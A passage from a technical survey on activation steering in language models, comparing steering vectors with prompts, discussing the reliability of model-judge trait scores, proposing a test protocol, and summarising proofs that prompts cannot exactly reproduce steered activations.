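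Their experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. They added random directions perpendicular to a steering vector, without checking that $J$ ignored those directions. Trait scores hardly changed. With ten random directions, the average difference was below 0.2 standard deviations for all five traits on both models. But the logits did change. For formality on Qwen, steering moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9.

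Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the logits more, by 57.8. This is expected, because replacing the vector removes one shift and adds another. If the two shifts are at right angles, the Pythagorean theorem gives a distance of 59.9, close to the measured value. The perpendicular vectors therefore had a substantial effect on the model's output that didn't show up in the trait scores.

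This warning about trait scores is useful and doesn't undermine the main conclusion that similar outputs are not enough to show a shared mechanism.

### How reliable are trait scores?

Trait scores usually come from a classifier or a model judge, and researchers often validate these scores against human ratings. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4.1 mini and three human experts who rated the personality traits expressed in 200 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o mini and one human annotator on 50 steered outputs.

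How well model judges agree with human raters depends heavily on the trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human ratings with the average scores of several model judges on 300 responses. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Averaging the scores for each of the 25 models gave much better agreement. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing models but unreliable for deciding whether a particular text is deferential. A test that compares outputs request by request needs a judge validated against human ratings of single texts for the trait being measured.

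When a judge chooses between categories, such as "formal" and "casual", some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a reader each call 80% of letters formal, they would agree on 68% of them even if their choices were unrelated, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

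Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges across about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, kappa was between 33 and 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement. They also found two judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but often depended on which answer came first. Repeating the same comparison wouldn't reveal this bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging every pair in both orders and, if the verdict changes, counting the pair as a tie or sending it to a person.

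Length can also affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues found only a very small bias towards longer answers, but they tested a single set of instructions for comparing pairs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. This could remove a letter's closing, which often shows how formal the letter is, so comparing letters of similar length would be safer. Researchers measuring behavioural fidelity should also report differences in length, because a proxy that writes letters twice as long as the steered model's isn't a close match.

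Topic is another source of error, since a scorer may treat legal vocabulary as a sign of formality. To test for this, Liu and colleagues freeze a trained style classifier, fit a linear map to its internal representations, and check whether the map can match a passage in one of their Bible translations with the same passage in another. If it can, the representations still contain information about content. The classifier may not use that information, so a researcher should also check whether its scores change when the topic changes but the style doesn't.

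### When the same model steers and grades

Suppose a user generates 16 drafts, keeps the one that scores highest on the embedding direction $d$, and reports that score as evidence of success. Even if readers would find all 16 equally formal, their scores would differ at random. If those differences follow a normal distribution, the highest score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average, which the user would mistake for a large improvement.

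Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, studied this problem in machine translation, where they call it *metric interference*. They generated 20 candidate translations for each sentence and used an automatic quality metric to choose the candidate most similar to the others. COMET and BLEURT are metrics based on trained neural networks, while chrF counts matching sequences of characters. For English to Chinese, the scores were:

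| How the translation was chosen | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output, no selection | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| Selected with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| Selected with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

When a neural metric was used to select translations, its own score rose while scores on the other two metrics fell. Similarly, selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a model judge, raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered the COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78. A lower score on another metric doesn't prove that the translations got worse, but Pombal and colleagues found similar distortions when they compared COMET with human ratings.

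Using a different scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 16 drafts, if the second scorer's errors had a 0.5 correlation with the first's, the second scorer would still score the winning draft about 0.9 standard deviations better than average. Pombal and colleagues found that selecting with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores for individual sentences, which they attribute to the close relationship between the two metrics.

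Style embeddings can be closely related too. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, reports that developers often train and test them on similar datasets and focus mostly on recognising authors. Kim and Jurgens's extra checks with LUAR and StyleDistance therefore reduce the risk of circular scoring but don't eliminate it. The same risk arises when a language model judges steered text that it wrote itself, which *MetaSteer* notes is common in steering research. A model from another company is a better judge, and people who don't know which system wrote each text are better still.

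### Comparing scores with people's judgments

The post-editing study by Baumler and colleagues shows that a style measure can diverge from a writer's own opinion. Participants rated how well each model-written draft represented their style, before and after they edited it. On average, their ratings improved by 0.56 standard deviations, almost the same as the improvement on the style measure, LUAR. For individual texts, however, the correlation between the two was only 0.244 within each participant's work, so either measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

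The writers' judgments and LUAR's results also differed on whether the editing was sufficient, because LUAR still detected the model's style in drafts that the writers found as representative as their unaided text. The writers may have overlooked some of the model's habits, or LUAR may respond to features that the writers don't consider part of their style. For example, edits that introduced unusual punctuation or likely typos made a text more similar to the person's other writing, but few people would want a model to imitate their typos. The measurement was also imprecise because Baumler and colleagues had only two unaided texts per person for comparison, both for different tasks from the edited drafts, such as an apology letter instead of wedding vows.

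The study therefore shows that a better LUAR score is weak evidence that a writer will recognise a particular text as their own, but it doesn't show which measure was right. A text that the writer approves of may still contain the model's habits. Recipients who know the writer well might notice them, but the study didn't ask any recipients.

Fidelity can also be measured by comparing a steered model's judgments with people's. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used prompts and several activation methods to steer three open models towards judging similarity by either size or kind. They asked the models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 46 round objects such as balls and oranges. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers. To measure how humanlike the answers were, they used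 2,500 judgments per method to make a two-dimensional map with similar objects close together, and compared it with a map made from people's judgments.

For kind, prompts were more accurate than the activation methods and produced more humanlike maps. For size, prompts were more accurate, but their maps were no more humanlike. This is possible because a model can answer more questions correctly and still make mistakes that people wouldn't make. With a written instruction, the correlation between Gemma 2 27B's maps and people's maps was 0.82 for kind and 0.63 for size.

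Studdiford and colleagues describe the maps as representations, but they built them from the models' answers, not their activations. The maps are evidence of intent fidelity if the aim is humanlike judgment, but they are not evidence of state fidelity.

### A test protocol

The following procedure would test a text-only proxy for a formality vector on an open model.

1. **Separate the data.** Build the vector and the proxy from the same example texts. Set aside 100 requests for choosing settings and another 100 for the final test, on topics that don't appear in the earlier data. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) separates its training and test items by topic in this way.
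2. **Choose several strengths.** Use three steering strengths, for example, and find a proxy setting with about the same average formality as each. Then fix all the settings before the final test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) similarly requires a steering method to control the behaviour, preserve the model's abilities and withstand changes to the input, all at one fixed setting.
3. **Generate repeated samples.** For each test request, generate two batches of ten letters without steering, two batches with the vector at each strength, and one batch with the proxy at each setting. With three strengths, this takes 11,000 letters.
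4. **Use an independent scorer.** Choose a judge that played no part in building or selecting the outputs, and have people rate a sample without knowing which system wrote each letter.
5. **Check coherence separately.** Otherwise a high formality score could hide a letter that doesn't make sense. Heyman and Vandeputte also adjust the steering strength until a method reaches a set level of coherence, so that they can compare trait scores at equal quality.
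6. **Compare the shifts request by request.** For each request, subtract the average unsteered score from the average steered score, and do the same for the proxy. At each strength, report the mean shifts, their correlation and the average absolute difference.

The two calculations in step 6 should use different unsteered batches. If both subtract the same batch, its random variation affects both shifts equally and makes them look more alike than they are.

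The remaining noise has the opposite effect and lowers the correlation. Suppose the true shifts vary between requests with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of individual letters for the same request vary with a standard deviation of 2. With $k$ letters per batch, two methods with identical true effects would have an expected correlation of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/k}$$

This limit is 0.11 with one letter per batch, 0.56 with ten and 0.83 with forty. A correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and the vector would therefore be close to the best possible result with ten letters, but would clearly indicate disagreement with forty. The researcher can estimate the limit by comparing the two vector-steered batches with each other, using a different unsteered batch for each.

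The same batches can show how closely the letters match in other respects, such as style. Suppose the average style distance is 2 between the two vector-steered batches, 10 between steered and unsteered letters, and 4 between steered letters and the proxy's. The distance of 2 is the noise level. Unsteered letters are 8 points above it and the proxy's letters are 2 points above it, so the proxy closes 75% of the gap.

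The choice of example texts also adds variation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) rebuilt steering methods from five subsets of the training data, with 24 examples per concept. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, one of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods improved the overall score by an average of 0.63, with a typical standard deviation of 0.12 between subsets. Rebuilding the formality vector from several subsets would show whether the difference between the proxy and the vector is larger than the differences between versions of the vector.

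## How does a prompt's effect inside the model differ from a steering vector's?

A written instruction and a steering vector can both make a letter more formal, but they change the model's activations in different ways. Steering usually adds the same vector to the activations at one layer, at every token of the reply. An instruction only adds tokens to the context, and attention heads carry information from those tokens to the reply. Measuring how the instruction changes the activations at the reply tokens allows a direct comparison with the steering vector.

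### Isolating what the prompt adds

As described in the previous section, Heyman and Vandeputte measure an instruction's effect by running the same reply through the model with and without it. At token $i$, the effect is the difference between the two activations:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

Rearranging gives $h_i^{\text{with}} = h_i^{\text{without}} + \Delta_i$. This is the formula for activation steering, with $\Delta_i$ in place of $\alpha v$. Any prompt fits it, because $\Delta_i$ is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal. The formula is informative only if the $\Delta_i$ follow a simple pattern.

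At a given layer, $\Delta_i$ includes the instruction's contributions from that layer and all earlier ones. Heyman and Vandeputte also estimated what each layer contributes alone. In the three models they examined, layers with broad contributions alternated with layers that added almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, their single-layer steering used the last layer with a large contribution or the layer just after it. A prompt therefore builds up its effect over many layers, while a vector added at one layer has to supply all of it there.

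### When would a prompt amount to a constant vector?

Two assumptions would reduce the prompt's effect to ordinary steering. One is that it always lies along a single direction $z$, so that

$$\Delta_i = c_i z \quad \text{for every token } i$$

where $c_i$ is a number. The other is that it has the same size at every token:

$$\lVert \Delta_i \rVert = \lVert \Delta_j \rVert \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

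If both hold, and the effect never reverses its sign, then $\Delta_i = \alpha z$ throughout the reply.

The equal-size assumption clearly fails. Heyman and Vandeputte plotted the size of $\Delta_i$ for sycophantic replies by Llama 3.2 3B and found strong effects at some tokens and hardly any at others. The strong effects tended to fall at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have become more or less sycophantic. They saw similar unevenness with other traits and models, but the evidence for where the strong effects fall comes from inspecting examples.

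In a letter, the instruction might matter a great deal where the model chooses between "Dear" and "Hi", and very little halfway through a long word. Suppose the prompt's effect is (3, 0) at the first of these tokens and (0.3, 0) at the second. The constant vector that best fits both is (1.65, 0), which is off by 1.35 at each token. That error is 0.45 times the prompt's effect at the first token and 4.5 times its effect at the second, where the vector has a much larger effect than the prompt.

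The single-direction assumption is harder to judge. The results below suggest that it works reasonably well for some traits and poorly for some formatting instructions. The direction may also depend on the prompt's wording. In Braun's comparison of steering vectors, those from very similar types of prompt had cosine similarities of at least 0.61, while those from less similar types could have much lower ones. This is only indirect evidence about the assumption, because each vector was an average over many contrasting texts, not the effect of a single prompt.

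### Why the effect varies from token to token

The unevenness follows from how attention works. For each new token, an attention head computes a weight $a_j$ for every earlier token $j$ and outputs the weighted average of their values $v_j$, the vectors that hold the information to be passed on:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

An instruction adds terms to both sums. The weights depend on the attending token, so the instruction may get a large weight at one token and almost none at the next.

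Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when steering could produce the same output. Suppose the instruction is one token with weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$, and the user's last token has weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$. Steering can replace the instruction if it gives the last token both roles, with the weight $a_n + a_p$ and the value

$$\frac{a_n v_n + a_p v_p}{a_n + a_p}$$

For example, if the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the instruction has weight 3 and value 6, the steered token needs weight 4 and value 5. Zhu and Zhu proved that a suitable vector exists if some change to the token's activation alters its weight but not its value.

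But the vector is tailored to one attending token. If the next token gives the instruction a weight of only 1, the steered token would need weight 2 and value 4 to match the prompt, but its value is still 5. The vector still matches the prompt for some attending tokens, and the error for the others grows at most in proportion to their distance from that group. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, lengthening the prompt or steering more tokens generally made the match worse. The proof covers one layer with all other activations held fixed, so it doesn't show that a vector can replace a prompt throughout the model.

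Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, reached a similar conclusion by treating the prompt as a change to the model's weights. After the attention heads, each layer passes the result through a small neural network that starts by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $u$ be the attention output for a token without the prompt and $u + \delta$ the output with it. The smallest change to $W$ that has the same effect as the prompt is

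$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,u^{\top}}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying out confirms it, since $(W + \Delta W)u = Wu + W\delta = W(u + \delta)$. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank 1, so its product with any vector lies along a single direction. In a layer with a residual stream, the exact replacement also needs an added vector, which Dherin and colleagues compare to a steering vector.

In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, replacing the context with these changes reproduced the intermediate outputs to about one part in a million. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this equivalence for the kind of layer used in Google's Gemma models.

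The equivalence holds for every prompt, including useless ones, because some rank-1 change can turn the output for any one nonzero input into any other output. The model itself never computes $\Delta W$. More important for steering, the required change differs between tokens, because $u$ and $\delta$ do. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a separate rank-1 update for each position in the text.

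Dherin and colleagues also looked for one fixed change that works tolerably well for all tokens, by minimising the total squared error over a sample of them. On a single-layer model, this change became more accurate on new inputs as the sample grew to 100, but it remained an approximation. They tested it only on regression problems, not on language.

### Giving each token its own strength

Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement models keep the single direction but drop the equal-size assumption. They add

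$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)$$

where $\alpha$ is still the overall steering strength. The new part is $\lambda$, which uses the activation at a token to estimate how strongly a prompt would have acted there. If $w \cdot h_i + b$ is 2 at "Dear" and −0.5 in the middle of a long word, $\lambda$ is 2 at the first and 0 at the second, so the vector leaves the second alone. Training sets $w$, $b$ and $z$ separately for each trait.

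To get training data for persona traits, they had a model answer questions under an instruction, and discarded answers that a model judge found incoherent or lacking the trait. The replacement model then processes the remaining answers without the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte compared two training objectives:

- **Matching activations.** Training minimises the squared difference between the replacement model's activations and those of the prompted model. If the replacement acts at only one layer, the error still counts that layer and all later ones.
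- **Matching text.** Training maximises the probability of the prompted answer, whatever happens to the activations along the way.

Constant vectors trained with the same objectives make it possible to separate the benefit of better training from the benefit of varying the strength. Other versions steer at every layer.

### Results on three benchmarks

The first benchmark, based on Chen and colleagues' 2025 *Persona Vectors* framework, tests whether steering makes a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. The table gives the average trait score out of 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. All the trained methods in the table were fitted by matching activations.

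| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 55.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 71.2 | 76.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained constant vector, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering was applied at one layer, training a constant vector instead of taking a difference of means added 16 to 26 points to the score, and varying the strength between tokens added another 11 to 25. When steering was applied at all layers, varying the strength made little difference.

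The activations suggest why. Heyman and Vandeputte computed the relative error from the previous section, which is 1 for an unsteered model. For sycophancy on Llama 3.2 3B, single-layer methods had errors above 1 at the layer where they acted, but below 1 in later layers. By layer 26, the effect of a constant vector added at layer 16 had begun to vary from token to token as the prompt's effect does. The later layers apparently redistribute some of the vector's effect across tokens.

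The replacement model that acted at all layers came closest to the prompt. From layer 10 onwards, its error was lower than the error between two differently worded instructions for the same trait. For this trait, one direction per layer with a varying strength is therefore enough to imitate the prompt's activations closely. The experiment shows that a trained intervention can imitate a prompt, whereas a text-only proxy has to do the reverse.

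The second benchmark, IFEval, tests instructions that a script can check, such as answering without commas, in JSON format or in a particular language. The table shows the percentage of format instructions that the replacement models and the prompt satisfied.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, matching activations | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
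| One layer, matching text | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, matching activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| All layers, matching text | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a vector for "multiple sections" can't specify. Without the five instruction types that need such details, the all-layer version trained on text beat the prompt on three of the four models. A constant vector at one layer scored at most 19.0% on any model, but Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the steering strength at 1 on this benchmark, and a larger strength might have helped.

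Combining the prompt with the one-layer replacement model trained on text raised the score from 72.5% with the prompt alone to 89.8% on Phi-3 mini, and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B. Coherence fell by 2.4 points on Phi-3 mini and 6.0 on Mistral. The prompt alone had evidently not moved the models as far in the same direction as they could go.

The third benchmark, AxBench, covers 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. A model judge scores whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and answers the question, and the benchmark combines these into a score from 0 to 2. The all-layer replacement model trained to match activations scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 on the 9-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.720 and 1.054 for prompting. On the smaller model, it scored higher than the prompt for expressing the concept (1.064 against 0.719) but lower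 for answering the question (1.427 against 1.760), so a user who cares mainly about the answer might prefer the prompt.

### When matching the activations doesn't help

On IFEval, training to match activations gave worse results than training to match text in all eight comparisons between replacement models. For several types of instruction, the activation error barely fell during training. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a single direction can't capture what the prompt does in those cases. Training to match text avoids this problem because it can find a different change to the activations that makes the right answer likely.

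Results on AxBench were mixed for replacement models acting at one layer. On the smaller Gemma model, they scored 0.367 when matching activations and 0.618 when matching text. On the larger model, matching activations scored higher, with 0.896 compared to 0.667 for matching text.

Even when methods imitated the prompt's activations closely, the closest match didn't always get the highest trait score. On Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer replacement model matched the activations better than the constant vectors did, but its average trait score was 92.5, compared with 95.8 for the constant vectors.

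An exact copy of the prompt's effect would produce the same answers and the same score, but on Qwen the replacement model scored 12 points higher than the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte trained it only on the prompt's successful answers and could adjust its strength, which they couldn't do with the prompt. Both probably helped it express the trait more strongly than the prompt did. This is good for intent fidelity, but it makes the replacement a less faithful copy of prompting.

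### Does steering have to continue throughout the reply?

A prompt comes before the reply and does not have to be added again at each new token. Zhu and Zhu tested whether a steering vector can work the same way. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few.

They tested it on four models with five tasks, including refusing harmful requests, writing politely and formatting the answer to a maths problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and reduced the models' accuracy on general questions or maths problems less. It even affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

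The effect could last in two ways. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations, as they would attend to an instruction. The altered activations also change the first words of the reply, which become part of the context. Once a reply has opened with "Sorry", for instance, a refusal is likely to follow without further steering. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

A steering vector that acts only at the start is closer to a prompt in its timing than one that acts at every token, so a text-only proxy may match one and not the other.

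### Reading a prompt's effect along a trait direction

Comparing whole activations shows how much a prompt changes them, but not whether the change is related to the intended trait. To measure that, researchers build a persona vector by taking the mean activation over replies that show the trait and subtracting the mean over replies that show its opposite. They then project activations onto this vector to get a score, as with an embedding direction.

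In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) measured this score at the last token of a system prompt, before Llama 3.2 3B wrote a reply. They had another model write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each level from 1 to 5, and tested how closely the score followed the requested level. The share of variation that a straight line explained ($R^2$) was 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

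System prompts move activations along a formality direction in a fairly orderly way. However, Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. They also found that shorter prompts gave larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a larger score doesn't always mean a stronger instruction. Most importantly, they compared the scores with the level the prompt requested, not with the trait in the model's replies, so a prompt that asks for level 5 and moves the activations a long way could still produce a reply at level 3.

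In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) studied replies from Qwen 2.5 7B in six economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give to another player. They collected 50 replies per game under each of five altruistic prompts, five selfish prompts and no added prompt. The altruistic prompts raised both the projection onto an altruism vector and the altruism rating from GPT-4.1 mini. Games with higher ratings under these prompts also had larger projections. Sun and Zhang show these relationships in charts but give no correlation, so it is unclear how well the projection would predict the rating of a single reply.

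They averaged the activations over the reply, so a high projection may partly reflect the generous words the model had already written. Subtracting the activations from a run of the same reply without the prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte do, would remove most of that contribution. GPT-4.1 mini had also chosen the examples for the vector, so the projection and the ratings could agree more than they would with an independent judge.

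The selfish prompts had little effect on either measure compared with no prompt. The model may have been selfish by default, or selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. Steering was also less reliable towards selfishness. A strength of 3 raised the average gift from $15 to as much as $55, but strengths below −2 increased the model's offers in two games when they should have reduced them. Measuring a trait like this with one number along one direction can therefore capture a push towards altruism but miss the effect of a selfish prompt.

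### Examples as evidence, steering as a change in prior belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study how examples in the prompt and steering combine to change the probability of a behaviour, whereas the comparisons so far concern activations. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, such as whether or not the right style is formal.

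In Bayesian reasoning, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are its prior odds multiplied by how much better it explains the evidence than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each formal example in the prompt adds evidence, but later examples add less than earlier ones. A steering vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior. With $N$ examples and a steering strength of $\alpha$, the probability $p$ of the behaviour satisfies

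$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{1-\rho}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, $\gamma$ is the weight of the examples, and $\rho$ sets how quickly their value declines.

Suppose $b = -4$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Sixteen examples contribute $\sqrt{16} = 4$, which cancels the initial leaning $b$ and gives a probability of 50%. The table shows other combinations.

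| Steering strength | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The same vector has very different effects depending on the prompt. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 10 percentage points with no examples and 38 with four or sixteen. The number of examples needed to reach 50% is

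$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

which is 16 without steering and 4 at a strength of 1.

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things that fit a persona, such as a narcissist. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers in that persona. They varied the number of examples and the steering strength, fitted the four parameters, and predicted the results at strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The correlation between predicted and observed values of $N^*$ was 0.97 on Llama, 0.91 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 on Gemma 2 9B.

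The equation also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.98) and on a task where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels (0.96). It did somewhat worse on personas the model already tended to adopt (0.87). These tests are easier than predicting a new persona because many of the omitted strengths were only 0.1 from strengths used in the fit.

It fails when steering is too strong. The usable range of steering strengths was about −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Outside that range, the probability drifted towards 50% (chance), even with many examples in the prompt. On another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

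The good fit supports the claim that examples and steering add in log-odds, but it gives weaker support to the claim that steering alters beliefs the model holds. The prior and the evidence are terms in the same sum, so the equation would fit the data equally well if steering were treated as extra evidence. Calling steering's contribution a prior assumes that it doesn't depend on the input.

The equation suggests how a user with text-only access could replace a vector with examples. In the table, 16 examples without steering give the same probability as 4 examples with a strength of 1, so 12 extra examples can replace the vector, but they match only its effect on the probability of the answer. The next section covers a proof that prompts generally can't reproduce steered activations exactly. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 random sets of examples and questions, and report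 that the equation describes these averages better than it describes the raw results. Twelve extra examples could therefore produce the same overall rate of formal answers as the vector but change different answers.

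## Can any prompt reproduce what a steering vector does?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, no prompt can exactly reproduce a steering vector's effect on the activations. Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), instead searches for short texts whose activations come close to the steered ones. For one behaviour, answering in German, these texts worked almost as well as the vector.

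### Prompts reach only separate points

With a vocabulary of three tokens and a maximum prompt length of two, there are three one-token prompts and nine two-token prompts, 12 in all. A real model may have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and accept much longer prompts, but you could still in principle list every possible prompt. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token position. The activations that prompts can reach are therefore separate points in a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call the regions between these points holes.

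A steering vector shifts one of these points. A prompt can reproduce the result only if the shifted activation lands exactly on another reachable point, which does sometimes happen. For example, Activation Addition builds a vector from a single pair of prompts, $v = h^{+} - h^{-}$. Adding $v$ to $h^{-}$ at a strength of 1 gives $h^{+}$, which the positive prompt already produces. The proof therefore has to show that adding a vector averaged over several examples doesn't also land on a reachable point.

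### The idea of the proof

The proof builds on a result about unsteered models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at their last tokens. They treated the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. For standard language models this function is analytic, which means it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2 - 3x + 2$ is zero only at 1 and 2, so a random number between 0 and 10 has zero probability of being either.

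The proof then needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. Such a setting shows that the distance between the activations isn't zero for all weights, so a model with random initial weights gives the prompts different activations with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that gradient descent preserves this property, because a training step can't flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

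Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a steered prompt $s$ and a candidate prompt $s'$. With $\Theta$ for the weights, they define

$$g(\Theta) = \big\lVert h_{s'}(\Theta) - \big(h_{s}(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

which is zero only if the candidate reproduces the steered activation. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's own activations, so $v$ depends on the weights too, and $g$ is still analytic. The remaining step is to find weights for which $g$ is above zero.

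Mishra and colleagues construct such weights by hand. When the two tokens they compare are at different positions, for example, they set almost all the weights to zero, so that an activation depends only on the token's position. A match would then require all the positive examples to have one particular length and all the negative examples another. The other cases are similar. Each candidate has zero probability of matching, and there are only countably many candidates, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

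The proof assumes that the model uses smooth activation functions, which Nikolaou and colleagues say all modern language models do, and that its training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of gradient steps. Each example set must contain at least two texts, which excludes the single-pair case. The texts must vary in length, and neither set may have a position where all its texts contain the same token.

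Chat models don't meet the last condition as stated, because their templates put the same tokens around every prompt. This is probably harmless, since a token that ends every text in both sets cancels out of $v$ in the part of the proof that uses the condition.

The theorem holds "almost surely" over the random initial weights, so a particular model could be an exception. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and rounding could make two different activations equal. In practice this seems to be rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation. They also found none in models whose weights had been rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

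A second theorem covers steering vectors designed to produce an activation that some prompt could also produce. Even if the steered activation matches the prompt's at one token, the two almost surely differ at the next. To reproduce steering throughout a reply, a prompt would have to match the steered activation at every token.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhu and Zhu, who fit a vector to a prompt at one layer. That is easier than fitting a prompt to a vector, because a vector can take any value.

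### Trying to turn steered activations back into prompts

Mishra and colleagues tested the theorem on three small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used a persona vector for "evil" and ten questions, including one about how to get ahead quickly in a career. Llama recommended setting clear goals and building a network when it wasn't steered, but recommended sabotage when they applied the vector.

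They used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, to search for a prompt that would produce the steered activations. An activation depends only on its own token and those before it, so SipIt can recover a prompt one token at a time. It tries the tokens in the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. For a 20-token prompt, this takes at most 20 passes through the vocabulary, whereas testing every 20-token prompt would be infeasible.

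SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations on all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced a matching activation.

Mishra and colleagues then took the closest token at each position, even though it didn't match. This usually produced the original question, which the model answered as it would without steering. Raising the steering strength on Llama didn't bring the activations closer to those of other tokens. Steering apparently moved them away from the original prompt without moving them towards a different one.

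SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, with each token in the corresponding position. A user who wants to change a model's behaviour would normally add an instruction to the question, which makes the prompt longer. The failure at the first token is therefore weak evidence about the prompts that people would actually try. In a separate test, putting worked examples before the prompt didn't bring the activations closer to the steered ones, even when the examples changed the model's behaviour.

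### How much does an exact match matter?

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that two different prompts don't produce exactly the same activations either. "Make this letter formal" and "Please make this letter formal" lead to different activations, although the resulting letters may be identical. So if a prompt doesn't exactly match a steering vector's effect on activations, that isn't evidence that the model will behave differently.

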